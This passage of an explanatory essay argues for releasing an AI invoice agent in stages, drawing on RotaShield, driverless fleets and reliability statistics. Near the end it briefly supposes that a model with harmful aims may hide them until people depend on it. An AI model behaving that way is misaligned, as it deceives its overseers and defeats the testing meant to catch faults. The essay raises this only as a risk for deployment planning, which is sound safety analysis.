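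The agent must also stay unchanged throughout. If the developer repairs it during stage 2, the earlier tasks are evidence only about the old version, and the next stage should be smaller.

### What drugs and driverless cars add

Clinical trials expand in stages, but approval usually removes the limit on the number of patients. Regulators then depend largely on doctors to report harm. Fifteen reports of bowel blockage led US authorities to suspend use of RotaShield. Such reports are cheap to collect and cover the whole population, but many cases go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug safely.

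RotaShield also shows that small stages can miss rare harms. Its trials included about 10,000 vaccinated infants, so a next stage three times as large would have included 30,000, with about three extra cases. The small stage would have limited the harm, but three cases could easily have been mistaken for chance. An AI developer can reduce this problem by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version and comparing the two groups.

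Driverless fleets grow more slowly than AI services because companies have to build or buy each car. Google once gave the US Congress data from 1.4 million miles of road testing, and by 2020 Waymo, its successor, had driven more than 20 million. Two stages, each three times as large as all past use, would have covered about the same growth. The invoice agent is scheduled to complete two such stages in about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a fleet grows by the same number of cars each month and *k* is 3, a year without failures supports confidence for about another year. An AI developer that moves straight to full use may reach the same multiple of past use within days.

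A serious accident can end the staged release of a driverless fleet. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had struck her. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise paused driverless operations across the United States. In Bishop and colleagues' model, one mishap likewise destroys all confidence. They consider that response reasonable early on but wrong for a mature fleet, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

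### The objection that staging experiments on early users

The first customers in a staged release bear a risk that nobody has measured, and they may not have agreed to it. A stage may also pass without failures by luck, and the developer has a commercial reason to treat that result as proof. Critics can fairly say that the argument depends on the initial 90% figure, which comes from the people who want to release the system.

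Releasing the system to everyone at once exposes more people to an unknown fault than releasing it in stages. Suppose the agent mishandles one real task in 10,000 because of a kind of invoice that the supervised test never included, and the developer takes four days to notice the fault and withdraw the agent. The agent would make about 86 wrong payments in stage 1, compared with 4,000 at full use. Early customers can also receive compensation and a clear warning, and an outside assessor can judge whether the initial confidence is justified.

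This reply works only if the harm is limited and the developer can learn from it, which isn't the case when a single failure could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. In the schedule above, the developer accepts up to a 10% chance that the backup is faulty and that records will eventually be lost. Accepting that chance of a catastrophe would be absurd. Raising the required confidence doesn't solve the problem, because to be 99% sure of a clean stage three times as large as past use, the developer must start 98% sure.

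Staging also gives no warning of a failure that begins only at full scale. A fraudster may wait until the agent handles enough money to be worth attacking, and a model with harmful aims may wait until people depend on it. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't return to an earlier stage.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. For the invoice agent, that could mean keeping the bank's approval rule after full release. If no safeguard can contain the worst failure, early stages without failures don't justify moving to the next stage.
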